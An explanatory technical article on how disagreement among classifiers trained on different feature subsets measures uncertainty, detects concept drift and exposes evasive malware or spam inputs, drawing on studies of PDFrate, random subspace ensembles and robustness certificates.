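# Disagreement among classifiers trained on different features: measuring uncertainty, detecting drift and flagging evasive inputs

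## What is a disagreement region?

A disagreement region is the set of inputs on which a group of classifiers disagree. A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Classifiers that do the same task using different information about each input usually agree on most inputs and disagree on a few. The group's answer tends to be least reliable on those few, and an operator can find them without knowing the correct answers.

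Disagreement among classifiers is useful because the data a classifier receives usually changes after training. Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed classifier receives, which may or may not reduce its accuracy. An evasive input is a malicious input, such as an infected document, that an attacker has altered so that the classifier accepts it as legitimate. Correct labels for new data usually cost money or arrive late, but the classifiers' votes are available immediately.

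### Features, boundaries and trees

Features are the measurements of an input that a classifier uses. *When a Tree Falls* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2016) studied PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files that extracts 202 features from each file, including the number of JavaScript objects and the relative position of the end-of-file marker.

If there were only two features, each file would be a point on a plane, and a two-class classifier would divide the plane with a line or curve called the decision boundary. With 202 features, the plane becomes a 202-dimensional space and the boundary becomes a surface. The classifier assigns every point to one side or the other, even a point far from all the training examples, and the label alone doesn't show how little evidence supports it.

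Many experiments on disagreement use decision trees. A decision tree classifies an example by asking a series of questions, where each answer determines the next question. Each question typically compares one feature with a threshold, such as whether a file contains more than two JavaScript objects. The last answer leads to a leaf, which assigns a class. A fully grown tree keeps splitting the training examples until each leaf contains only one class. Because no leaf mixes classes, the tree classifies its training data perfectly, but its leaves give no indication of how uncertain a prediction is.

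### Ensembles and random subspaces

An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called members, whose votes an operator combines, usually by majority. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the aim of the technique as better predictive performance, which was also Ho's aim in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests* (1998). A decision tree that fits its training data perfectly often does worse on new data, which is called overfitting. The usual remedy is to prune the tree, but the pruned tree fits the training data less closely.

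Ho kept the trees fully grown and varied the features each one used. For each tree, the method draws a random subset of the features and grows the tree on all the training examples using only that subset. The subset is the tree's feature view, and the result is a random subspace ensemble, also known as feature bagging. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible views, far more than are needed. On four public datasets with between 9 and 180 features, Ho trained ensembles of up to 100 trees, each using half the features. On all four, the ensembles beat a single tree that used every feature. The method can work poorly when there are few features, because examples that differ only in the features left out of a view become indistinguishable, so small views can lose the information that separates the classes.

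A tree's prediction stays the same when an input changes only in features the tree was not trained on. Ho valued this because it makes each tree generalise differently. It also means that drift or evasion confined to a few features can split the vote, by changing the predictions of trees trained on those features but not the predictions of the others.

Random forests, the kind of ensemble PDFrate uses, are similar to ensembles of classifiers trained on different features, but no tree is limited to one fixed set of features. Smutz and Stavrou describe each tree as getting a random part of the training data and trying a new random subset of features at every split. Sampling the training examples is a separate technique called bagging. In *Random Forests*, Breiman lists both bagging and the random subspace method as ways to make trees differ.

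### From votes to a region

Let v be the vote share, the fraction of members that vote for a given class, say "malicious". Agreement measures how far the vote is from an even split:

agreement = |2v − 1|

It is 0 when the members divide evenly and 1 when they are unanimous, and it does not matter which of the two classes v refers to. The operator picks a threshold θ between 0 and 1 and treats an input as uncertain when its agreement is at most θ. Unpacking the absolute value gives the region in terms of votes:

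|2v − 1| ≤ θ

−θ ≤ 2v − 1 ≤ θ

(1 − θ)/2 ≤ v ≤ (1 + θ)/2

Suppose 13 of 20 members vote "malicious" and 7 vote "legitimate". Then v = 13/20 = 0.65 and agreement is |1.30 − 1| = 0.30. At the common setting θ = 0.5, the region runs from v = 0.25 to v = 0.75, so the input is uncertain, even though a plain majority vote would label it malicious.

| θ | Vote shares in the region | Most lopsided split of 20 members that still counts as uncertain |
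|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 11 to 9 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 13 to 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 15 to 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 17 to 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 19 to 1 |

The interval of vote shares is always θ wide. Raising θ catches more of the inputs that the ensemble gets wrong, but also withholds a verdict on more of the inputs that it gets right. The number of members limits which values agreement can take. Agreement moves in steps of 0.1 with 20 members, but with two members it can only be 0 or 1, so every θ below 1 gives the same region.

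### Counting votes or averaging probabilities

The literature has several names for this quantity. Smutz and Stavrou call it "mutual agreement" and write it as |v − 0.5| × 2, which is |2v − 1| rearranged. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, speak of an ensemble's margin instead, and place an input inside it when

|p(−1) − p(+1)| ≤ θ

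where p(−1) and p(+1) are the probabilities of the two classes, averaged over the members. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the left side equals |2p(+1) − 1|. If every member casts a plain vote, which amounts to a probability of 0 or 1, then p(+1) is simply v and the two definitions coincide. They differ only at the very edge. Smutz and Stavrou count a vote share of exactly 25% or 75% as a confident verdict, while the formula of Sethi and Kantardzic includes it in the region. In a forest of 1,000 trees nobody would notice. In an ensemble of 20 it decides the fate of every 15-to-5 split.

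Voting and averaging differ more when members report graded probabilities. If 20 members each put the chance of "malicious" at 0.6, their votes are unanimous and agreement is 1, but averaging gives p(+1) = 0.6 and agreement 0.2, which is uncertain at θ = 0.5. The opposite can also happen. If 13 members say 0.95 and 7 say 0.45, the 13 to 7 vote is uncertain, but the average is 0.775 and agreement is 0.55, so the input falls outside the region. Averaging therefore mixes disagreement between members with each member's own uncertainty. The two methods barely differ for fully grown trees. Ho estimated a tree's probability for a class as that class's share of the training examples in the leaf, and almost all leaves of a full tree hold a single class, so averaging those shares gives the same decision as a vote.

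### The margin that the region imitates

The word "margin" comes from the support vector machine, a classifier with a built-in uncertain zone. Its linear form computes a score w·x + b, where x is the list of feature values, w is a list of weights, one per feature, and b is a constant. The sign of the score gives the class, and the boundary is the flat surface where the score is 0. Many such surfaces may separate the training examples, and training selects the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended this method to data that no flat surface can separate without error.

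The margin consists of all inputs with |w·x + b| ≤ 1. An input's distance from the boundary is its score, ignoring the sign, divided by ||w||, the length of the weight vector. The two edges of the margin, where the score is +1 and −1, therefore lie 1/||w|| on either side of the boundary, and the full width is 2/||w||. Training minimises

½ w·w + C Σ ξᵢ

where ξᵢ measures how far training example i falls short of its own side of the margin. The left-hand term favours small weights and hence a wide margin, and the constant C sets the price of letting examples stray into it. Some training examples normally end up inside, so even stable data puts a certain share of inputs there.

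Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers return only a label. To give them a margin, Sethi and Kantardzic combine them in a random subspace ensemble and use its disagreement region, which they call a "pseudo-margin". In their main experiments, the ensemble had 20 trees, each trained on half the features, and θ was 0.5.

The geometry of a disagreement region only loosely resembles that of a support vector machine's margin, which is a strip whose constant width is fixed during training. The region's shape depends on the members' boundaries, and an operator can reset θ at any time after training. If two trees each see a different feature and vote "malicious" above some threshold, the thresholds divide the plane into quarters. Both trees vote "malicious" in one quarter and "legitimate" in the opposite one. The other two quarters form the disagreement region, which extends as far as the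 axes do, so an input can be far from the point where the thresholds cross and still be uncertain. An ensemble of identical copies has no disagreement region, because its members always vote the same way.

Sethi and Kantardzic expect the two kinds of margin to behave alike because a linear support vector machine also spreads its weight over many features. This expectation is plausible for ordinary drift but unreliable for deliberate attacks. Smutz and Stavrou reproduced an attack on a single support vector machine that moved malicious files out of the uncertain zone, to scores typical of harmless files.

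### Where the idea came from

Researchers first used disagreement to choose which examples to label, a problem known as active learning. In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in *Query by Committee* to train a committee of classifiers on the same labelled data, then request the label of an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, which is an agreement of 0. If all the rules that fit the labels collected so far divide evenly on an input, either label will eliminate half of them. The label therefore provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can yield. A large committee drawn at random from the remaining rules is a practical way to find such inputs. In the two toy problems they analysed, error fell exponentially with the number of labels, whereas with randomly chosen examples it fell much more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion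 to the number of labels. However, finding an input that splits the vote takes longer as the committee improves, because its members disagree on fewer inputs.

Ho measured agreement to check that the trees in a forest were different enough to be worth combining. For each pair of trees, Ho recorded the share of inputs to which both gave the same class. Ho warned that the choice of inputs can ruin the estimate. Fully grown trees agree on the training data by construction. They will seem to agree much less than they do in practice if they are tested on random points far from any real data, because their boundaries there are arbitrary. Measuring how large a disagreement region normally is therefore also requires realistic inputs that the members did not train on.

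Kuncheva's 2008 paper, *Classifier Ensembles for Detecting Concept Change in Streaming Data*, pooled change detectors, though Sethi and Kantardzic list it among the methods that use disagreement between models. For unlabelled data, she ran 15 detectors with different settings, each measuring how well new points fitted the existing clusters, and raised an alarm when at least two fired. Over 100 simulated runs, the pool missed the change once, while the single detectors missed it between 4 and 13 times. She also gave an example of harmless drift. If two classes move symmetrically away from the boundary, the data has changed but the old classifier is still the best one.

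*Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues, 2009) introduced disagreement between classifiers as a drift signal, using spam blogs. Chinavle and colleagues trained each classifier on a different kind of feature, such as words, HTML tags or outgoing links, reasoning that a spammer is unlikely to change everything at once. Their "mutual agreement" is the share of inputs that two classifiers label alike, the same formula as Ho's estimate. For the word and tag classifiers, it fell from 76% on blogs from 2005 to 69.5% on blogs from 2006. Retraining only when mutual agreement fell below 95% of its starting value took 1.2 retrainings on average, compared with 14 on a fixed schedule. Chinavle and colleagues acknowledged that the signal is limited because two classifiers can agree and both be wrong.

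A pairwise figure describes a stretch of data, so it cannot single out one suspicious file. Smutz and Stavrou built on this work by comparing all the members' votes on one input. These votes can still be counted in pairs (in a 13-to-7 split, 99 of the 190 possible pairs of members agree), but the count now describes a particular document, which an operator can quarantine or inspect. A year later, Sethi and Kantardzic applied the per-input test to whole streams of data and tracked margin density, the fraction of inputs that falls in the disagreement region.

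## Why must the classifiers see different features?

Classifiers that all rely on the same evidence change their votes together when that evidence changes. Suppose a detector of malicious PDF files combines 20 classifiers, and one feature, the number of JavaScript objects, separates malicious from legitimate files almost perfectly on its own. If all 20 classifiers are given this feature, training will make each of them depend on it. An attacker who finds a way to lower the count then flips all 20 votes from "malicious" to "legitimate". Agreement stays at 1, so the detector never marks the file as uncertain.

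Now suppose that only ten members use the dominant feature, and the other ten classify the same files from the remaining features. The same change flips the first ten members' votes, but the other ten members' votes can't change because the features they use haven't changed. The vote share falls from 1 to 0.5 and agreement falls from 1 to 0, which puts the file in the middle of the disagreement region.

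A random subspace ensemble produces such splits by chance. If each of 20 members draws half the features, the number X that hold any given feature follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10. At θ = 0.5, counting 15-to-5 splits as uncertain, the altered file falls in the region whenever X is between 5 and 15:

P(5 ≤ X ≤ 15) = 1 − 2 × 6,196/2²⁰ ≈ 0.988

Here 6,196 is the number of ways, out of 2²⁰, in which four or fewer members can hold the feature.

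The example also needs the remaining features to be good enough to classify files without the dominant one. If they aren't, half the members' predictions are close to random, and many files are uncertain before any attack. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that real data with many features usually contains several sets of features that each support an accurate classifier. They tested the idea on artificial data with two features and one decision tree per feature, training on 500 points and testing on 500 more from a changed distribution. When one feature drifted, error and margin density both rose by 50 percentage points. Error rose by the same amount when everything drifted at once, but margin density did not change, because the trees were wrong about the same points. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such a drastic shift rare in practice, which is reasonable for ordinary drift, but an attacker has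 an incentive to cause one.

### The experiment with 100 support vector machines

An ensemble's members can also be trained on different examples instead of different features. *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2015) compared the two options using the attack that had moved malicious files out of a single support vector machine's uncertain zone. The attack follows the slope of the classifier's score towards "legitimate" and steers the altered file towards areas where legitimate files are estimated to be common. On average, the single machine put the probability that an altered file was malicious at only 8.9%.

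They then built ensembles of 100 support vector machines, varying the share of features and the share of training examples that each member received. They tested each ensemble on 100 files from each of two versions of the attack. In version A the attacker knew PDFrate's features, and in version B the attacker also knew its training data. The table counts a malicious file as exposed if the ensemble labelled it malicious or uncertain.

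| What each member received | Legitimate files accepted | Ordinary malicious files exposed | Evasions exposed, version A | Evasions exposed, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of features, all examples | 2 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 7.5% of features, all examples | 41 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% of features, all examples | 93 | 98 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% of features, all examples | 94 | 98 | 5 | 1 |
| All features, 12.5% of examples | 100 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
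| All features, 25% of examples | 100 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| All features, 50% of examples | 100 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| All features, all examples | 100 | 98 | 0 | 0 |

Varying the training examples exposed no evasions, probably because support vector machines trained on different samples of the same files give similar weights to the same features. Their boundaries nearly coincide, so a file that crosses one crosses them all. Smaller samples also made the individual classifiers worse at recognising ordinary malicious files. Smutz and Stavrou were surprised that no smaller sample did better than the full training set, though they acknowledge that their training set may have lacked variety.

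Varying the features worked only within a narrow range of subset sizes. The 5% ensemble flagged almost every evasion, but it also flagged 98 of the 100 legitimate files. On PDFrate's full set of 202 features, 5% is about 10 features per member and 10% is about 20. Smutz and Stavrou's original study of PDFrate had found that error dropped rapidly until the classifier had at least 20 randomly chosen features. This is consistent with the rise in accepted legitimate files from 2 at 5% to 93 at 10%. The 10% ensemble still flagged nearly all the evasions, but at 12.5%, with about five more features per member, the ensemble flagged almost none.

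This sudden drop is a practical problem because testing on ordinary files doesn't reveal it. An operator who tuned the ensemble on known legitimate and malicious files would slightly prefer 12.5%, which accepts one more legitimate file and exposes the same number of malicious ones. The operator would discover that this setting is useless against the attack only by testing it on the attack files, and may not have examples of the next attack.

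The drop may be partly an effect of the threshold. If the attack gives most files similar vote shares, a small shift can push nearly all of them past the 25% edge of the region. A higher θ would then only change where the drop occurs. A breakdown of the 10% ensemble's verdicts, which Smutz and Stavrou repeated in 2016, is consistent with this. It lists 97 exposed evasions for version A instead of 99, and the ensemble labelled none of the 200 altered files malicious. Every exposed file was uncertain, and in all but one of them most members voted "legitimate", so the attack had removed many of the "malicious" votes but not quite enough to move the files out of the uncertain region.

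The experiment is good evidence that feature views matter more than data samples for this classifier and this attack. It is weaker evidence that feature views stop a determined attacker, because the attack targeted a single support vector machine rather than the ensemble. Smutz and Stavrou argue that the ensemble has no single predictable boundary to attack, but they did not test an attack that follows the slope of the members' average score. They saw no similar need to tune random forests, though they left the number of features tried at each split for later study.

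### A model that relies on few features

In 2017, Sethi and Kantardzic found a similar problem in drift detection using logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, and the type of penalty determines how the model divides weight among features that carry the same information. Suppose two identical features need a combined weight of 1. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so it is 1² = 1 if one feature has all the weight but only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if they share it equally. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values, so it is 1 either way and doesn't favor sharing. It also tends to push many weights to exactly zero.

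A model with an L1 penalty is therefore like the detector with one dominant feature. A change in the few features it uses can move an input from one confident verdict to the other, and changes in the discarded features don't affect its score. On a set of 11,055 web pages, some of them phishing, a single L1 model detected no drift, and accuracy was 86.9%, the same as without drift detection. A random subspace ensemble of decision trees detected one drift, and retraining brought accuracy to 90.8%.

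The same L1 model worked when Sethi and Kantardzic used it for the members of a random subspace ensemble. Each member still relied on few features, but it had to choose them from its own random subset of the features, so the ensemble as a whole spread its weight over more of them. On four security datasets, they found no statistically significant difference in final accuracy between this ensemble and the other detectors that spread their weight, although a test on so few datasets would detect only large differences.

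Most of the evidence against the single L1 model comes from two of the four datasets. The model missed the phishing drift, and on one collection of emails it scored 85.3%, compared with 92.8% for the tree ensemble. On another collection it did slightly better than a linear support vector machine, 87.8% against 87.3%, and on network traffic it scored almost the same as the support vector machine. A model that relies on few features is more likely to miss drift, but whether it does depends on which features drift.

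### When does disagreement track error?

For a task with two classes, there is an exact relation between disagreement and error. Pick an input and two members at random. Let e be the members' average error rate, d the probability that the two members disagree, and b the probability that both are wrong. With only two classes, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so

d = e + e − 2b

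e = d/2 + b

An operator without labels can measure d but not b. If d rises by 4 points and b stays the same, average error rises by 2 points. But an increase in b can also raise error by any amount while d stays the same. In the artificial example where everything drifted, the whole increase in error came from b.

If the two members are drawn independently, they disagree on an input with probability 2v(1 − v), which equals (1 − agreement²)/2. The quantity d is the average of this probability over all inputs.

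Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, used the probability of joint error to bound the error of the majority vote. For two classes, their result is

e − d ≤ majority error ≤ min(e, 2e − d)

Suppose the members are wrong 10% of the time on average. If d is 15%, the majority is wrong at most 5% of the time. If d is 4%, the majority is wrong between 6% and 10% of the time. If d is 0, the majority is wrong exactly as often as its members, so voting doesn't help. For a given average error, then, more disagreement means a better ensemble, because members that err on different inputs outvote each other's mistakes. A split vote on a particular input still means a less reliable verdict for that input.

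The upper bound requires a condition that Theisen and colleagues call competence. Roughly, inputs on which a minority of members are wrong must be at least as common as inputs on which a similarly sized minority are right. More precisely, for every t between 0 and ½, the share of wrong members must fall between t and ½ at least as often as it falls between ½ and 1 − t. The condition held in most of their tests, with small violations on two of seven language tasks. But checking it requires labels, and it could fail on a stream full of inputs built to fool 80% of the members.

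Theisen and colleagues also measured the ratio d/e. On a two-class task, the probability that a second member is wrong when the first is wrong is b/e, which equals 1 − (d/e)/2. A ratio below 1 therefore means that the second member repeats the first one's mistake more than half the time. They found ratios below 1 on all seven language tasks, most of them with two classes, for ensembles of 25 copies of BERT, a neural network for text. The copies had different random starting points but read the same input. In random forests, the ratio rose as the trees grew and levelled off once each tree fitted its training data perfectly. Unlike the larger neural networks, larger forests of this kind did not lose their disagreement.

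If the members' errors are independent, disagreement does limit error. Take two classifiers that are wrong on fractions e₁ and e₂ of one class, both below a half. If their errors on that class are independent, they disagree on a fraction

e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) = e₁ + e₂(1 − 2e₁)

of it, which is at least e₁ and, by symmetry, at least e₂. Two such classifiers cannot agree often and be wrong often.

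This idea underlies co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998. In co-training, two classifiers that see different features label examples for each other. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester proved in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* that agreement on unlabelled data can bound error if the two sets of features are independent given the true class. Suppose the first classifier contradicts the second on a fraction a of the inputs that the second assigns to a class. With enough data, the first classifier's error on that class is at most about a/(1 − 2a), so 10% disagreement limits error to about 12.5%. A few labels are still necessary, because two classifiers that both swap the classes agree as often as two correct ones.

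Their example of suitable views is a phrase and the words around it, which are roughly independent once the type of phrase is known. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) also covers a weaker condition, called expansion, which roughly requires enough inputs on which one view is confident and the other is not. Splitting a feature list in half at random does not guarantee either condition.

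Smutz and Stavrou's 2015 data gives an idea of how far real errors are from independent. They ran two versions of PDFrate on 12,000 files from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, half of them malicious. The newer version found 3.68% of files uncertain and would have misclassified 1.9% by majority vote. For the older version, the figures were 18.9% and 18.1%. Smutz and Stavrou present the uncertain rate as a way to estimate error without labels. It ranked the two versions correctly, but it was almost twice the newer version's error rate. It was close to the older version's error rate only because the many errors it missed were nearly offset by uncertain files that would have been classified correctly. Of the older version's 2,169 errors, 851 were on files not found uncertain, as were 100 of the newer version's 228. In both cases, at least three quarters of the trees voted for the wrong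 class in around four in ten errors.

### Views that differ only in name

Correlated features raise b because members with different features can still depend on the same fact. Suppose a detector measures JavaScript in k ways, such as the number of objects, their total length and their share of the file, and any member that has one of these features relies on it. If each view contains half the features, about 1 − 0.5ᵏ of the members have at least one of the k. Removing the JavaScript flips 50% of the votes if k is 1 and 75% if k is 2, which is the edge of the region at θ = 0.5. If k is 3, it flips 87.5%, and the ensemble confidently accepts the file.

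Smaller views tolerate more duplication. If each view contains 10% of the features, the flipped share is about 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which stays below 75% until k reaches 14. This may partly explain why small views worked better in the support vector machine experiment. However, the 5% ensemble showed that views can also be too small to classify ordinary files.

Correlation between features can sometimes help the defender. Smutz and Stavrou note that PDFrate's interdependent features made it harder to build a malicious file with a chosen set of feature values, because changing one feature also changed others. But this doesn't obstruct an attacker who can alter the features' common source. The most extreme common source is the program that extracts them. When attackers hid a malicious PDF in a compressed part of a harmless one, PDFrate's extractor could not detect it, so no choice of views would have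 helped.

Different features can also overlap less visibly, when they are computed from the same measurements. In one of their experiments, Theisen and colleagues gave every member its own randomly generated features, but computed each feature from all of the input's measurements. Once the members had many more features than they needed to fit their training data, d/e fell below 1.

Conversely, members can disagree without using different features. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes systems of nine language-model voters that detected harmful German social media posts. Voters that differed only in their portion of the training data agreed closely, much like the support vector machines trained on different samples. The disagreement came mainly from combining different language models or training methods. On one task, agreement across the nine voters was only 0.142,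 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The aim was a more accurate vote, though, and a specialist designed to disagree with the other voters can split the vote on ordinary posts.

Different models can also share a bias. *Wrong Together* (2026) examined AI models that simulate human users and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all of them. Disagreement still helped to identify bad estimates. Given one valid and one invalid estimate, the models disagreed more on the invalid one 71% of the time for absolute levels and 87% of the time for differences between levels. This is probably because subtracting one estimate from another cancels much of the shared bias, leaving errors on which the models disagree.

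## How many features must an input change to cross the region?

To get a malicious input accepted without suspicion, an attacker must make a clean crossing. This means moving the input past the decision boundary and out the far side of the disagreement region, where the members agree again, this time that the input is legitimate.

The usual measure of its cost is the number of features that change. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined the attacker's cost as

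cost(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

where x* is the input the attacker would ideally send and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. If every feature is binary, such as whether an email contains a given word, and every price is 1, the cost is simply the number of changed features. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) applies the same count, known as the L₀ distance, to ensembles of trees. The count ignores how far each feature moves.

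Lowd and Meek measured how many feature changes it took to get spam past two filters with almost 290,000 binary features. Both filters add up feature weights and compare the total with a threshold. A simulated spammer did not know the weights, but could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. The spammer started from a legitimate message, undid every difference from the original spam that it didn't need to get past the filter, then looked for single changes that could replace two others. This procedure never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes, and in the experiments it never exceeded 1.5 times the minimum.

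Choosing from a dictionary of 23,000 words, the spammer changed a median of 23 words to get past a naive Bayes filter and 10 to get past a maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek attribute the difference to the maximum entropy filter having more large weights. These figures count only the changes needed for a "legitimate" verdict, and crossing the region cleanly would take more.

### One feature per member

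An idealised model shows how many more features the attacker must change. It starts from an example in Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*. The model has D binary features, all equally informative. A malicious input has the malicious value in every feature, and the attacker changes m of them to the legitimate value. Let v be the share of members that vote "legitimate".

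Suppose first that there are D members and each reads a different feature. Then v = m/D, and the input is in the disagreement region when

(1 − θ)/2 ≤ m/D ≤ (1 + θ)/2

D(1 − θ)/2 ≤ m ≤ D(1 + θ)/2

The region is therefore θD features wide. With D = 10 and θ = 0.5, it runs from 2.5 to 7.5 changed features. An input enters it at three changes, wins the majority vote at six, and leaves at eight. To avoid the region as well as win the vote, an attacker must change eight features instead of six, and in general about θD/2 more. An attacker who stops at six or seven gets the input accepted but leaves it in the region, where the operator can see it. Adversarial margin density is the fraction of evading inputs that fall in the region.

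*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018) gives a small example of the same effect. One change is enough to get spam past a single decision tree, and two are enough to get it past a majority vote of three trees. If the filter picks certain pairs of trees and accepts a message only when both vote "not spam", the spammer needs at least three changes.

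Sethi and colleagues, citing Lowd and Meek, write that a robust ensemble by design forces an attacker to modify a majority of the features. This is true in the idealised model, but Lowd and Meek tested single linear filters, not ensembles, and 23 words out of 290,000 features is far from a majority.

### Several features per member

Members usually see more than one feature. Now let each member have a random view of J features and vote with the majority of them, so that it votes "legitimate" when more than J/2 of its features have changed. Over all possible views, the share of such members is a hypergeometric probability:

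v = Σ C(m, j) · C(D − m, J − j) / C(D, J), summed over all j > J/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With D = 10 and J = 5 there are 252 views. If four features have changed, 60 of these views contain exactly three of them and 6 contain all four, so v = 66/252 ≈ 0.26.

| Changed features (m) | v with one feature per member | v with five features per member | Agreement with five features per member |
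|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

Larger views narrow the region because the more features a random view contains, the more likely its majority is to match that of the full set. With six of ten features changed, 60% of one-feature members vote "legitimate", compared with 74% of five-feature members. If every member saw all ten features, they would all switch together and could disagree only over how to break a tie at five changed features.

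| θ | Region, one feature per member | Changes for a clean crossing | Region, five features per member | Changes for a clean crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 to 6 | 7 | 5 only | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 to 7 | 8 | 4 to 6 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1 to 9 | 10 | 3 to 7 | 8 |

With five-feature members and θ = 0.25, a clean crossing takes six changes, the same as plain evasion, so the attacker needs no extra changes to cross the region. A very low θ can also miss ordinary drift. With 20 trees and θ = 0.05, only a 10-to-10 split counts as uncertain, and Sethi and Kantardzic found that this setting missed the drift in their phishing data. They recommend values between 0.25 and 0.75.

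The difference in the region's width between small and large views grows with the number of features, D. At θ = 0.5, the region is D/2 features wide for one-feature members and, by a normal approximation, about 0.67√D wide if each member uses half the features. PDFrate extracts 202 features. With that many, plain evasion takes 102 changes in this model, while a clean crossing takes 152 with one-feature members and 106 with views of 101 features.

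This narrowing is probably too gradual to explain on its own why the ensembles of support vector machines stopped exposing evasions when their views grew from 10% to 12.5% of the features. In the model, that change shrinks the region only from about 29 features to about 26.

The formula also averages over all possible views, while a real ensemble has only a few. With 20 randomly drawn five-feature views and θ = 0.5, an input with six changed features has about a 37% chance of crossing cleanly, and one with seven has about a 98% chance. An attacker who knows the views can improve these odds by choosing which features to change.

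### The worst case

The model assumes that a member follows the majority of its features, but a real member may follow only one or two of them. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved a limit that holds however the members decide. Their classifier takes a vote over random subsets of k of an input's d features. If ρ features change, the vote share for any class can shift by at most

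Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

This is the fraction of subsets that contain at least one changed feature. The other subsets are unchanged, so the classifiers trained on them vote as before.

For k = 1 the limit is ρ/d, the same as the result for one-feature members, so their clean crossing already takes as few changes as possible. For views of five features out of ten, the limit is 0.50 after one change and 0.78 after two. In the worst case, two changes therefore achieve the clean crossing that took seven under the majority rule. The detector with one dominant feature is an example of this worst case, because one change flipped every member that held the feature.

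Very small views are safer but reduce accuracy, as they did with the support vector machines. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, Levine and Feizi's classifier was about 32% accurate when each vote used 5 pixels and about 97% accurate when each used 45. At 45 pixels, the median image had a guarantee, with high probability, against any change to 8 pixels or fewer.

Another option is to give each feature to only one member. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) uses this to protect forests. Changing b features can affect at most b of the separate views, so 2b + 1 views are enough to leave a majority of trees untouched. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) turns the same idea into a guarantee for each input. Each flipped vote narrows the gap between the two classes'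 vote counts by two, so the verdict is safe if the number of changed features is at most half the gap, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

The same reasoning applies to the disagreement region. Suppose T members with separate views call an input malicious with agreement A. The attacker must change at least T(A − θ)/2 features to enter the region and more than T(A + θ)/2 to leave it on the benign side. With 21 unanimous members and θ = 0.5, the attacker must change at least 6 features to enter and at least 16 to leave on the benign side.

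In practice, members rarely all agree, so the guarantee is usually below the maximum, which is 10 features for 21 members. Hammoudeh and Lowd used 21 members to predict temperatures from 128 features and house prices from 352, counting a prediction as correct if it was close enough to the true value. The median guarantee was 4 features for temperatures and 3 for house prices, with accuracies of 76.1% and 65.5%. At settings with a median guarantee of one feature, the accuracies were 85.3% and 84.6%. A guarantee is a minimum, so an actual attack might need to change more features.

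Random subspace ensembles have overlapping views. Hammoudeh and Lowd show that this overlap makes finding the exact guarantee NP-hard in general, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case. An operator of such an ensemble can calculate a cautious bound or simulate attacks, but may not be able to calculate the exact minimum.

### The margin of a linear classifier

The width of a support vector machine's margin can also be measured by how many features an input must change to cross it. Changing binary feature i moves the score w·x + b by |wᵢ|, and crossing from one edge of the margin to the other requires a change of 2. The minimum number of changes is therefore the smallest number of weights whose absolute values add up to at least 2. This assumes that the attacker can change the features with the largest weights. An input that starts farther from the margin on the malicious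 side needs more changes.

Suppose the absolute values of 20 weights sum to 4. If every weight is 0.2, crossing the margin takes ten changes. If one weight is 2 and the other 19 share the rest equally, it takes one. The geometric width of the margin, 2/||w||, differs much less, from 2.24 in the first case to 0.97 in the second. With D equal weights, the number of changes is √D times the geometric width, but when a single feature has all the weight, the number of changes equals the width. A margin that looks wide geometrically may therefore take few changes to cross.

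Crossing the margin always takes at least 2/max|wᵢ| changes, so a defender can raise this minimum by limiting the largest weight. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) tests this on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, using 10,000 binary features. It compares an ordinary support vector machine, one with a cap on every weight, and an ensemble of 50 machines, each trained on a random half of the features and 80% of the training examples. Averaging the scores of 50 linear machines gives the same result as one linear machine with their average weights. A heavily weighted feature is missing from about half the machines, which lowers its average weight.

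| Classifier | Largest weight, on average | Fewest changes that could cross the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 2.5 | 1 |
| Random subspace ensemble of support vector machines | 1 | 2 |
| Support vector machine with capped weights | 0.5 | 4 |

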